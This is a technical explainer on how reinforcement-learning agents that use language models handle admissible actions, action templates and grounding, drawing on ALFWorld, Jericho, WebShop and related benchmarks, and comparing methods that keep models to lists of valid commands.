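# Language models as planners in reinforcement-learning agents: admissible actions, action templates and grounding

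## What are admissible actions, action templates and grounding?

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. Its actions change its surroundings and sometimes earn a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In many recent agents, a language model proposes the actions as text. The model has useful general knowledge, such as that apples tend to be in kitchens and that fridges make things cold. But few of the sentences it can write are commands that a particular robot, game or web page can carry out. Designers therefore narrow the model's choices by fixing the wording of commands, listing in the prompt the commands that would work at that moment, or passing the agent's observations back to the model so that its next proposal fits the scene.

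An *admissible action* is an action that the environment can carry out in its current state. Many papers use the term "valid action" instead. An admissible action may still be pointless or harmful.

### One task in a simulated kitchen

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a household simulator of the same name, in which an agent reads descriptions of a room and types commands. One of its tasks is to "put a cool apple in microwave". The goal is odd because the simulator fills in its goals from fixed patterns. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the start of an attempt at this task.

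The first observation lists 24 places in the kitchen, including ten cabinets, two drawers, a fridge and a microwave, but doesn't mention an apple. The agent types `go to cabinet 1` and learns that it has arrived and that the cabinet is closed. It then types `go to cabinet 1` again, and the environment returns "Nothing happens." Next it tries `open cabinet 1`, which works, but the cabinet is empty. The agent still has to find the apple, pick it up, cool it with the fridge, carry it to the microwave and put it inside.

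The repeated command failed because the agent was already at cabinet 1, even though the command was spelled correctly and the cabinet exists. A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before an action can work, and ALFWorld tracks such facts explicitly in a notation from automated planning. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, four facts describe the situation: the player is at a microwave, a mug is in it, the microwave is closed, and the microwave is openable. The command to open it is admissible, and carrying it out replaces "closed" with "open". Being openable is an *affordance*, something the object lets this agent do, and it still holds after the microwave is opened, whereas the precondition of being closed does not.

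### Templates, lists and grounding

An *action template* is a fixed command pattern with slots, such as `take OBJ from RECEP`, where `RECEP` is a receptacle such as a shelf, drawer or fridge. ALFWorld needs only about a dozen templates, but their wording varies between prompts. For setting an object down, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) uses `put obj in/on recep`, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses `put [object] on [object]`, and *LifeMem* (2026) uses `move OBJ to RECEP`. *LifeMem* also includes a rule in its prompt that forbids any other format, presumably because models kept using `put`.

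Templates determine a command's grammar but little else. With 30 objects and 24 places, `take OBJ from RECEP` alone yields 720 commands, nearly all of which would fail at any given moment. When Shridhar and colleagues filled in all the templates, some scenes had thousands of commands per step.

An *admissible-action list* gives the agent every action that is admissible at the current step. When the agent is in front of the closed cabinet, the list would include `open cabinet 1` and commands to go to the other 23 places. It would leave out `go to cabinet 1`, and also `cool apple 1 with fridge 1`, since the agent is holding nothing. The list changes after every action. In their ALFWorld prompt, Feng and colleagues give the model the current observation, then the list, and ask it to reason and choose one entry. The simulator produces the list, and some simulators do this by trying commands out.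 The code for *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) provides the list only in the text version, not in the version with a simulated body and camera.

*Grounding* means tying the model's words and choices to what is present and possible in its environment. A list of admissible actions provides much of this grounding, but a template provides almost none, because `go to sofa 2` fits the pattern even in a room with one sofa. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) report this mistake in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that ALFWorld numbers objects of the same kind and reuses the numbers across scenes, so an agent often names the right kind of object but adds a number from another scene.

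Grounding also depends on the environment. The text version of ALFWorld lets an agent put certain objects into any receptacle, regardless of size, but in the physical simulation a large pot may not fit into the microwave. The same command can therefore be admissible in one version of a kitchen and inadmissible in the other.

### Four kinds of failure

A *malformed action* is output that cannot be parsed as an action in the agreed format. Feng and colleagues require the model to put its command between a pair of markers. If a reply discusses chilling the apple but has no command between the markers, the simulator has nothing to execute. A command is also malformed if its verb appears in no template.

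An *inadmissible action* is well formed, but its object is absent or its precondition does not hold. The second `go to cabinet 1` is inadmissible. Kruengkrai and Yoshino sort their examples into three groups. Some commands are physically infeasible, like closing a side table. Others name an absent object. For example, one agent tries to take pencil 3 from a table that holds only a CD, a credit card and a keychain, then walks to the bin and tries to drop the pencil there. The rest name a place that does not exist, like the second sofa.

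Many studies group malformed and inadmissible actions together as *invalid actions*. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) count every step on which no action ran, whether the cause was the parser, the grammar or an unmet precondition. They find far more of these failures when the prompt omits the list of admissible actions. The environment's feedback encourages this grouping. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" both for commands that fail and for commands that change nothing, without giving a reason. Shridhar and colleagues noticed early on that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, because it has learned nothing that would change its choice. Some later prompts explain the message. The instructions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, for example, say that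 "Nothing happens" means the action was invalid and that the agent should try other options.

An action can also run without error and achieve nothing. An agent could open and close cabinet 1 for the rest of the episode, and every command would be on the list. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. In one successful run that Feng and colleagues print, the task is to clean a kettle and put it on a shelf. The agent visits the coffee machine, a countertop and a stove burner before it finds the kettle on a second countertop. It then needs five more commands to take the kettle, carry it to the sink, clean it, walk to the shelf and put it down. All nine commands were admissible. The first three did not find the kettle, but the agent had to search because it did not know where the kettle was.

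Finally, an admissible action can be harmful. ALFWorld doesn't illustrate this well because its reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, not on what else it does along the way. WebShop, a simulated online store that Feng and colleagues also use, illustrates it better. A shopping agent there can find the right product, select the wrong option and press the purchase button, which in a real store would charge someone for the wrong item. Admissibility is therefore separate from whether an action is a *permitted action*, meaning one that a safety or security rule allows. Pressing the purchase button is admissible whenever the page shows it, even if no rule allows the agent to spend the money.

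### The reinforcement-learning loop

The *state* is everything that is true in the simulator at a given moment, including the contents of the closed cabinets. The agent never sees it whole. It receives an *observation*, in ALFWorld a sentence or two about the last command's result, and has to infer the rest; researchers call this partial observation. The agent's command is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and in the agents discussed here that rule is often the language model itself. In symbols, the agent draws its action at step $t$ as

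$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid g,\, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, the $o$'s and earlier $a$'s are what the agent has seen and done so far, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi$. The environment then updates its hidden state and returns the next observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps (50 is a typical limit in ALFWorld). A language model writes a command token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before.

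The history in that formula matters because observations can be incomplete. Feng and colleagues point out that after an agent has cleaned an apple, the next observation may mention only that it is carrying an apple. The same would be true after cooling one, so an agent with a short memory could lose track of having used the fridge. *ARLArena* (2026), a comparison of training methods for language-model agents, keeps only the last two turns in its ALFWorld prompts.

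Rewards are also sparse. Kruengkrai and Yoshino describe ALFWorld as giving the agent a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 at every other step. In their example, an agent that has to put a book on a sofa picks up the book, tries and fails to close the side table, and then completes the task. If training credits each action with the total reward that follows it, the failed attempt to close the table gets as much credit as picking up the book.

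Two training methods recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. It also limits ("clips") how much the policy can gain in one update by moving away from the version that collected the data. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but scores each attempt relative to the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, in standard deviations from the group average.

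### Three jobs for the language model

A language model can serve as a *planner over skills* that someone has built or trained separately. The model chooses `go to sofa 1`, and other software turns this into camera movements, rotations and steps forward. The agent can do only what its skills allow, and a sensible plan can still fail in execution. Shridhar and colleagues measured how much execution problems reduced the success rate of their 2020 agent, whose planner was a small text-generating network by today's standards. In unfamiliar rooms, the planner solved 35% of tasks in the text version. In the physical simulation, it solved 26% when the researchers gave it perfect object recognition and let it teleport between places, and 10% when it had to rely on a learned object detector and a navigation program.

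In other systems, the model is the *policy* and picks every action. Early agents of this type used a fixed model and a carefully written prompt. In newer work, such as *RewardFlow* and *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026), reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. How invalid actions are treated then affects training as well as execution, because the model learns from every action it tries.

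The model can also be a *generator of candidates*. It writes a few plausible commands for the current situation, and a separate learner, trained on reward, ranks them and picks one. The language model's weights can then stay fixed, but the learner cannot choose a command that the model didn't suggest. Shridhar and colleagues used a simpler version of this design to recover from failed commands. After a failure, their agent tried its five best alternative wordings in order until one worked, using only the text generator's own ranking.

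Where a restriction applies depends on the model's role. A planner is restricted to a catalogue of skills, which rarely changes. A policy is restricted to the set of admissible actions, which changes at every step. When the model generates candidate actions, designers can filter them before ranking, after ranking, or not at all.

### The test environments

Five environments supply most of the evidence.

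Jericho lets programs play text adventures written for human players, such as *Zork*, from the late 1970s. The reward is the game's score, and the games accept a much wider range of commands than ALFWorld, which has about a dozen templates.

ALFWorld is the text counterpart of ALFRED, a visual benchmark of household chores. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, with 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones.

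ScienceWorld is a simulated world that an agent explores through text to complete simple science tasks. It scores the agent's progress from 0 to 100 and returns the message "No known action matches that input." when it cannot interpret a command.

VirtualHome represents household activities as short programs. Each program is a sequence of steps, such as walking to the fridge and opening it, that a simulated character performs. Researchers have used it to test language models as planners because a plan written in free-form English has to match the available steps before the character can carry it out.

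BabyAI-Text is a text version of BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors, keys and coloured balls. The agent has the same six basic moves at every step, such as turning left, going forward and picking something up. Wording an action is therefore rarely a problem, and the main difficulty is choosing one that makes progress on the task.

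## How is a list of admissible actions built in a simulator?

A simulator can build the list by executing many commands and keeping those that work, or by checking its own rules against the current situation. Jericho tries commands because its text adventures are compiled programs, with the preconditions for actions scattered through the code rather than listed in a table that another program could read.

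### Counting the possible commands

Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, the paper that introduced Jericho, worked out how many commands an agent faces in such a game. If the game recognises a modest 700 words and the agent may write any four of them in a row, there are

$$700^4 \approx 240 \text{ billion}$$

possible commands. Templates shrink that number a great deal. A typical game has about 200 of them, with at most two slots each, so filling every slot with every word gives

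$$200 \times 700^2 = 98 \text{ million}.$$

Jericho obtains the templates by decompiling the game, since each one corresponds to a routine in the game's code. The number of possible commands varies widely between games. The short game *9:05* has about 7 million, from 82 templates and 296 words, while *Anchorhead* has about 1.3 billion, from 260 templates and 2,257 words. *Zork I* is close to typical, with 115 million.

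Only a tiny fraction of these commands do anything at a given moment. Hausknecht and colleagues gave the number as perhaps a hundred in the 2019 version of their paper and changed it to ten in the 2020 conference version (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu et al., 2020). Both are round numbers for illustration, but ten looks closer to the truth for *Zork I*. The 2019 version prints a 19-step run in which the lists of admissible actions have between 4 and 19 entries, with an average of about eight.

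### Jericho's procedure

To find those few commands, Jericho does the following at every step of the game:

1. It saves the complete state of the game.
2. It collects the names of the objects at hand, either from the noun phrases in the room's description or from the game's internal records.
3. It takes a template and fills the slots with a combination of those objects.
4. It executes the command and checks whether the game world changed. If so, the command goes on the list.
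5. It restores the saved game and tries the next combination, until it has been through all the templates.

The check in the fourth step relies on the *object tree*, the game's record of where everything is. A room is the parent of the things in it, and the player is the parent of the things they carry. When `take leaflet` succeeds in *Zork I*, the leaflet moves from the mailbox's branch of the tree to the player's, and Jericho detects the change. At the start of the game, while the mailbox is still closed, only four commands pass the check: `south`, `open mailbox`, `west` and `north`.

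Restoring the game is essential because some trials kill the player. In an example from Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start*, the player attacks a troll, misses, and is beheaded, and one line of code then restores the game. Physical machines cannot be restored this way. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) raises this as a limit on the whole approach, since a robot that tries a wrong action may break.

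The procedure is also slow. Even with ten nearby objects instead of the full 700-word vocabulary, there are up to 200 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 trials per step. The number is lower when many templates have one slot or none, and higher in a cluttered room. Jansen and Côté (2022), in *TextWorldExpress*, write that hundreds of thousands of combinations are common, and they measured Jericho at one step per second on a single processor thread. One of the agents below trained for 1.6 million steps on each game, split across 16 parallel copies. At one step per second per copy, that would take about 28 hours, and the researchers trained the agent five times on each of 32 games. According to Jericho's *Frotz Environment* reference page, Jericho can now run the trials in parallel, which makes the search faster but doesn't reduce the number of trials.

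Even an exhaustive search can miss actions that change only a global variable, such as a hidden counter, and leave the object tree unchanged. Hausknecht and colleagues call such failures rare. The search will also miss any action on an object whose name it failed to collect in the second step. Microsoft therefore describes the result as a "best-guess list". The search can also wrongly include commands that have no effect. In *Zork I*, for example, a thief moves around independently of the player, so a simple before-and-after comparison could attribute his movement to the player's command. Jericho has an option to detach such characters from the tree.

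The list also omits commands that only provide information, because Jericho counts an action as valid only if it changes the world, even if the game can carry it out. In the printed run, the player holds the leaflet and the list includes `put down leaflet` but not `read leaflet`, although the game accepts `read leaflet` and prints the text. `look` and `inventory` are missing for the same reason. A person would use these commands to gather information, so the software issues both at every step for the agents that Hausknecht and colleagues trained, then restores the game.

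### Lists derived from rules

Simulators that researchers build for the purpose can avoid most of this. TextWorld, an engine for generating text games, keeps a record of which facts are currently true. Shridhar and colleagues built the text version of ALFWorld on TextWorld. ALFWorld's rules state each action's preconditions, so a program can find the admissible actions by checking those preconditions against the current facts. For example, it can list a command to open the microwave without opening it and then undoing the result.

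Jansen and Côté designed their engine, TextWorldExpress, to produce the full list of admissible actions as it writes out each scene. In its cooking game, for example, `dice carrot` appears only when the agent is holding both a carrot and a knife. The engine runs at about 32,000 steps per second from Python, compared with 300 for TextWorld and 1 for Jericho. It can also explore every path through a game in advance and store the results, which raises the speed to about 316,000 steps per second.

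The list accounts for only part of these differences. The three original TextWorldExpress games are much simpler than *Zork I*, with at most 15 types of action and 11 locations, and Jansen and Côté also optimised the rest of the code. To get this speed, somebody has to program each game's rules into the engine, which they estimate takes about a day per game. A list derived this way is only as good as the rules, and those of ALFWorld's text version ignore the size of objects.

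### Agents that choose from the list, and agents that compose commands

Hausknecht and colleagues compared two learning agents that use Jericho's list very differently. Both are small neural networks that learn *Q-values*. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes a given action now and then acts as usual, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

The first is the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), which other researchers had designed for games that present the player with a menu. It reads the observation and one entry from the list, computes a Q-value for that pair, and repeats this for each entry. It then chooses at random, with probabilities that favour high values:

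$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{Q(o,a')}},$$

where $o$ is the observation and $A$ is the list. At the start of the printed *Zork I* run, the trained network gives `open mailbox` a value of 15.78, `west` 13.64, `north` 12.94 and `south` 12.68. By the formula, the agent opens the mailbox about 82% of the time. It never has to compose a command.

Template-DQN does compose its commands. It has one output that scores the templates and two that score words for the slots, and it combines the highest-scoring template with the highest-scoring words. For *Zork I* this means 237 + 697 + 697 = 1,631 scores instead of 115 million. The saving comes from scoring each part independently, and that is also the method's weakness. `take` may be the best template and `north` the best word, but `take north` is useless. In a fairy-tale game called *Gold*, the agent produced `undo wristwatc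 with overripe`, which the game interpreted as an attempt to unlock something with a pumpkin. (The missing letter is harmless, since these games read only the first six or nine letters of a word.)

Template-DQN still depends on the list of admissible actions during training. Hausknecht and colleagues added a second training signal that raises the scores of templates and words in currently valid commands and lowers the scores of the others. They judged the action space too large to explore without this signal.

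Two agents that did not use the list served as a comparison. One picked at random from eleven common commands, such as the compass directions and `take all`. The other, NAIL, was a program for playing unfamiliar games. It used hand-written rules to draw a map and to work out which commands had failed, and a language model to decide what to do with objects. It played each game once, without training. The table gives each agent's score as a share of the maximum, averaged over the games.

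| Agent | Chooses from | Use of the list | Average completion (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 fixed commands | None | 1.8% |
| NAIL | Commands built by hand-written rules | None | 4.9% |
| Template-DQN | All templates and words | Training signal | 6.1% |
| DRRN | The list | Every step | 10.7% |

(The text of the 2020 version gives DRRN's result as 1.7%. This must be a misprint, as the scores in its own table average about 10.7%.)

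### Why choosing from the list won

Each game ended after 100 *valid* steps. Failed commands did not count towards this limit, so they cannot fully explain Template-DQN's results.

Hausknecht and colleagues point to the way Q-learning updates its estimates. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the best value it now expects:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a') - Q(o, a),$$

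where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $o'$ is the next observation. The maximum favours whichever action the network happens to overrate. Suppose that all the actions are worthless and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates will then be about 1.5 on average, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. DRRN takes its maximum over a handful of listed actions, whereas Template-DQN takes it over every template and word, and the researchers did observe more overestimation in Template-DQN. DRRN also had more practice, with 1.6 million steps against 1 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the list.

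Choosing from the list did not always produce the higher score. In *Omniquest*, a dungeon game, Template-DQN scored 16.8 out of 50 and DRRN, which chooses from the list, scored 5. Many of the valid commands there share a template, so an agent that learns about templates has less to learn than one that evaluates each command separately. In *Acorncourt*, a short game that needs a high proportion of complex commands, DRRN scored 10 out of 30 and Template-DQN scored 1.6.

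### Restricting the slots

One way to limit the number of words that can fill a template is to allow only words for things the agent has come across. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) took this approach with their agent KG-A2C in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*. As it plays, the agent extracts facts from the game's text and stores them in a *knowledge graph*, a network of three-part statements such as "kitchen, down, cellar". It tests whether a noun refers to something in the game by trying to examine it.

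KG-A2C addresses the `take north` problem by picking a template first and then filling its slots one at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. A mask removes words that are not in the graph. The agent extracts eight usable words from the opening scene of *Zork I*. With eight words instead of 697, the game's 237 templates yield about 15,000 commands rather than 115 million. The mask also lets through a few random words, since a puzzle sometimes requires naming a thing the agent hasn't encountered.

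The agent beat Template-DQN on 16 of 28 games and tied it on seven. In six of the ties, neither agent earned a point. In *Zork I*, it scored 34 out of 350, compared with 9.9 for Template-DQN and 32.6 for DRRN in the earlier study. So an agent that composed its own commands could do as well in that game as one that picked from a list of admissible actions.

Tests with parts of the agent removed are less favorable to the mask. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht report that the full agent, KG-A2C, did better than an unmasked version on ten games and worse on six, though the scores they print come to nine and seven. In *Zork I*, the templates and the training signal from Jericho's list, which Template-DQN also uses, mattered far more. A version that wrote commands word by word, without templates, reached only 8 points, even though the researchers made it execute a known valid command half the time during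 training. A version that kept the graph but lost the training signal from the list scored nothing.

These scores are also low by human standards, though by less than the percentages suggest. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht asked ten people who knew the genre to play *Zork I* for the first time. Five scored about 40 points before the troll killed them, three died with 5 to 15, and two reached about 70. Specialised agents have improved slowly on the 2019 results. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports 44 points. These agents are networks trained on the games themselves, so their scores don't indicate what a frontier language model can do.

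### Why researchers call the list a handicap

Hausknecht and colleagues call the list a *handicap*, meaning an aid that makes the game easier for the agent, and ask researchers to state which handicaps an agent uses. Jericho offers several others, including a fixed random seed, the ability to save and restore, and access to the object tree. The list deserves particular attention because it both spares the agent from writing commands and reveals facts about the hidden state.

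The living room in *Zork I*, for example, contains a trophy case, a sword, a lantern, a door that appears to be nailed shut, and a large rug. The rug covers a trap door to the underground part of the game, but the description doesn't mention it, so a human player has to think of moving the rug. The agent in the printed run receives a list of nine commands that includes `push rug`. The list omits `west`, the direction of the nailed door, so the agent doesn't need to try the door. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) gives a more direct example, in which there must be a locked box if `unlock box` is on the list.

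The list is a function $A(s)$ of the hidden state $s$, so an agent that receives it observes more than the observation $o$ alone. Two states with identical descriptions may have different lists, which lets the agent tell them apart. Without the list, the agent would have to estimate from its history whether an action will work. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) trained a classifier to estimate this, and notes that when different states look the same, the estimated probability may stay near one half.

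Yao and colleagues tested how much an agent that is given the list needs to understand the text. They trained DRRN on 12 Jericho games, then trained a second version with every observation and listed command replaced by a fixed random vector. This version could recognise text it had met before, but not what the text meant or whether two sentences were similar. Its final scores averaged 25% of the maximum, compared with 21% for the ordinary version. A third version received readable commands but only the location name from each observation. Its final scores averaged 12%, but the best scores it reached during training averaged 35%, close to the ordinary version's 38%.

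They attribute this to the list making the set of choices small enough to memorise. An agent that plays one game repeatedly, with about eight options at each step, can learn which option earns points without using the meaning of any word. When they varied the games' random events between attempts, the scores dropped to around 17%, but the ordinary and scrambled versions still performed about equally. The experiment shows that a good score with the list is poor evidence that an agent understood the text, though it doesn't show that language is useless for these games. Yao and colleagues urged the field to put more effort into settings without the list. One earlier alternative was CALM, which *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes as using the language model GPT-2 to propose 30 candidate commands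 in place of the list.

Scores with and without the list therefore measure different abilities, and recent papers report both kinds. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) gives its language-model agents the valid actions at every step of ten Jericho games. *PriorZero* (2026) configures *Zork I* with an action space of 55. In *Playing With AI* (2026), language models play the same game by typing free-form commands. A higher score in either of the first two papers would not show that its agent plays better than those in the third, which have to come up with actions such as pushing the rug on their own.

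In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model writes code to support a game-playing agent. Some of the 145 text games used print the available moves, and the researchers removed these hints on the grounds that agents in many real settings have to work out from feedback what is allowed. They note that with the hints left in, the code could copy the legal moves from the prompt, and the results were better.

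## How is a language model held to the list?

A language model can write a command that isn't on the list even when the list is in its prompt, unlike DRRN, which evaluates one listed command at a time and can only choose from the list. Designers have five ways of dealing with this, ranging from a request in the prompt to software that blocks every token that would lead to an unlisted command. The strict methods guarantee a listed command, but they can make the agent carry out one that the model gave very little probability.

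### Showing the model the list

The simplest method is to include the list in the prompt and ask the model to choose from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for ALFWorld and WebShop in *AdaStep*. As with Feng and colleagues' prompt, the model reasons and then puts its action between two markers, but nothing prevents it from writing an unlisted command there. During training, each invalid action subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward and success adds 10, so an agent that makes 20 invalid attempts and then finishes the task still receives 8.

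Instructing the model to choose from a list of admissible actions adds little more than the list to the prompt, works with any model, and leaves the model free to reason. However, it doesn't guarantee that the model will choose a listed action. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that most language models of the time could not follow such restrictions exactly, especially models with fewer than 65 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

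*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of a WebShop agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. At one step, the model writes `search[<query>]` without replacing the placeholder with a search term. WebShop's list contains this template because no list could hold every possible search, so the model has to fill the slot itself. Two steps later, the model correctly names the two admissible actions in its reasoning, `search[<query>]` and `click[search]`, but then writes the malformed action `search[<query>] and click[search]`. The log provides examples of the kinds of mistake that occur, but no estimate of how often a frontier model would make them.

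### Matching free text to the nearest action

A designer can also let the model write freely and have other software translate the result. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, using VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They asked GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models, for plans for tasks such as "make breakfast". The plans were plausible, but most could not run. Some steps had the wrong form, such as "I first walk to the bedroom". Others used words outside the simulator's vocabulary ("microwave the chocolate milk") or used a word in the wrong sense ("open TV" for switching it on).

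To translate these phrases, Huang and colleagues used a second language model that turns a phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. At each step, the planner writes several candidate phrases $\hat a$, and the software picks the command

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; \max_{\hat a}\,\bigl[\cos\bigl(f(\hat a), f(a)\bigr) + \beta\, P(\hat a)\bigr],$$

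where $A$ is the set of commands, $f$ produces the vectors, $P(\hat a)$ is the planner's average log-probability per token, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The software then adds the chosen command to the prompt in place of the original phrase, so the planner continues from what the character will actually do. If even the best score is below a threshold, the plan ends there instead of continuing with a poor match.

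Across 88 test tasks in seven simulated homes, the share of plans that could be executed rose from 18% to 79%. The full method also chose a worked example similar to each task, so the mapping was not the only cause of the rise. Human judges found the translated plans correct somewhat less often than the originals. This may be partly because the simulator has no command for some of the proposed actions. For "ordering pizza", the closest a human annotator could get in VirtualHome was walking to a computer, switching it on and typing.

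In this study, a plan was executable only if the simulator could parse each step and each step's preconditions held. Huang and colleagues ruled out repeated trial and error in the simulator on the grounds that it would give the planner privileged information. Their set $A$ therefore contained commands that the simulator understands, whether or not they would work at that moment. Mapping a phrase onto such a set removes malformed actions but can still allow inadmissible ones, such as taking milk from a closed fridge.

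If $A$ contains only currently admissible commands, the result always runs, but it can be a different action from the one the model proposed. Liu and colleagues traced one such case in ALFWorld. The agent was standing at a garbage can with an apple to throw away. Its reasoning was right ("I need to move the apple to the garbage can"), but it wrote `go to garbagecan 1.` with a full stop. That command was inadmissible because the agent was already there. The list had 29 entries, including the one it needed, `move apple 2 to garbagecan 1`. The software that collected the data then repaired the command as follows:

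1. It looked for an exact match on the list and found none.
2. It looked for an entry with a matching beginning and found none.
3. It counted the words that each entry shared with the model's text. `go to cabinet 1` shared "go" and "to", and `move apple 2 to garbagecan 1` shared "to" and "garbagecan". The number did not count for either, because the model's version was "1." with the full stop attached.
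4. With the two entries tied at two words each, it kept whichever came first on the list.

ALFWorld therefore executed `go to cabinet 1`. Over three consecutive steps, the agent walked to the cabinet, walked back, and threw the apple away.

The full stop did not affect the outcome. Without it, both entries would have shared three words with the model's text, and the software would have broken the tie the same way. Liu and colleagues also give the inadmissible proposal as the more fundamental cause. If the software had passed the failed command on, ALFWorld would have returned "Nothing happens", and the agent could have tried again from the same place. Huang and colleagues' threshold partly guards against this kind of error, but the ALFWorld software had no threshold and chose at random as a last resort.

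A log that keeps only the executed commands would show an agent wandering off for no reason, with no invalid action anywhere. Liu and colleagues keep the model's original text as well. The repair also complicates any calculation that needs the probability of an action. The probability of an executed command $a$ is now the total over every text $u$ that the repair rule might turn into it:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{u} \pi_{\text{text}}(u \mid h)\; \Gamma(a \mid h, u, A),$$

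where $h$ is the history and $\Gamma$ is the repair rule. Nobody can enumerate all those texts, so Liu and colleagues' comparison methods use the probability of the command's own wording as a stand-in.

### Answering with a number

*Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024) avoids translation by turning the list into a multiple-choice question. The prompt numbers the admissible actions, and the model answers with one token. The software blocks every token that isn't an option label, so the answer always picks an action on the list.

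Zhou and colleagues compared the running time with that of scoring each action separately. In a standard language model, the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the text's length. They take a prompt of about 500 tokens, 500 admissible actions and 5 tokens per action as typical of their benchmarks. Scoring the actions one at a time then takes about

$$500 \times (500 + 5)^2 \approx 128 \text{ million}$$

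units of work, and reading them all in one numbered list takes

$$(500 + 500 \times 5)^2 = 9 \text{ million}.$$

The ALFWorld list in the garbage-can case had only 29 entries, but the numbered list still has a similar advantage, taking 0.4 million units against 7.4 million for scoring each action. This comparison assumes that the software processes the whole prompt again for every action. If it stores and reuses its work on the shared prompt, and the list is left out of that prompt, scoring 500 actions takes about 1.5 million units, which makes the numbered list the slower method.

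A one-token answer also leaves no room for reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues added a second language model that writes a short analysis of the situation before the first one picks a number. Both were versions of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 74% of attempts with the analysis and 66% without it, but that gap could be chance because each figure is based on only 100 attempts. The effect was much clearer in a taxi game that ends at the first invalid move, where the agent picked up its passenger in 58% of attempts with the analysis and 6% without. But the second model had learned to imitate analyses written by GPT-4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge rather than the extra room to reason.

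Numbering the commands can also introduce errors. The model has to match a number to a command that may be hundreds of tokens back, and its choice can depend on a command's position in the list.

### Scoring every listed action

The model doesn't have to write anything for software to find out which command it considers most likely. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called GLAM that feeds the model the prompt followed by each possible command in turn. If command $a$ consists of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, its probability after prompt $p$ is the product

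$$P(a \mid p) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid p, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}).$$

A softmax over the list then turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{\log P(a \mid p)}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{\log P(a' \mid p)}}.$$

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so this divides each command's probability by the total for the list. The ratios between the commands' probabilities don't change. If the model assigns opening the cabinet three times the probability of going to the fridge, the agent is three times as likely to open the cabinet.

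Carta and colleagues considered two alternatives to scoring. Free text would have needed a mapping rule like those above. A new output layer with one output per command would have needed only one pass through the model, but it would not have used what the model's existing output layer had learned about language. Scoring avoids both problems and works with any list of text commands, but it takes a pass through the model for every command. Even with only six commands in BabyAI-Text, Carta and colleagues had to divide them among several copies of the model, which cut the time almost in proportion to the number of copies.

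Tan and colleagues use the same two formulas in a system called TWOSOME, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and point out a problem with them. Each token's probability is less than one, so every additional token makes a command less probable. In their example from the cooking game Overcooked, `pick up the tomato` is the best move, but it has more tokens than `serve the dish`. Their preferred remedy, *word normalisation*, divides the log-probability by the number of words $W_a$ in the command before applying the softmax:

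$$\log P_{\text{word}}(a \mid p) = \frac{\log P(a \mid p)}{W_a}.$$

With invented numbers, and these two commands as the whole list, the effect looks like this:

| Command | Words | Log-probability | Chance of being chosen | Log-probability per word | Chance after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pick up the tomato` | 4 | −4.0 | 40% | −1.0 | 55% |
| `serve the dish` | 3 | −3.6 | 60% | −1.2 | 45% |

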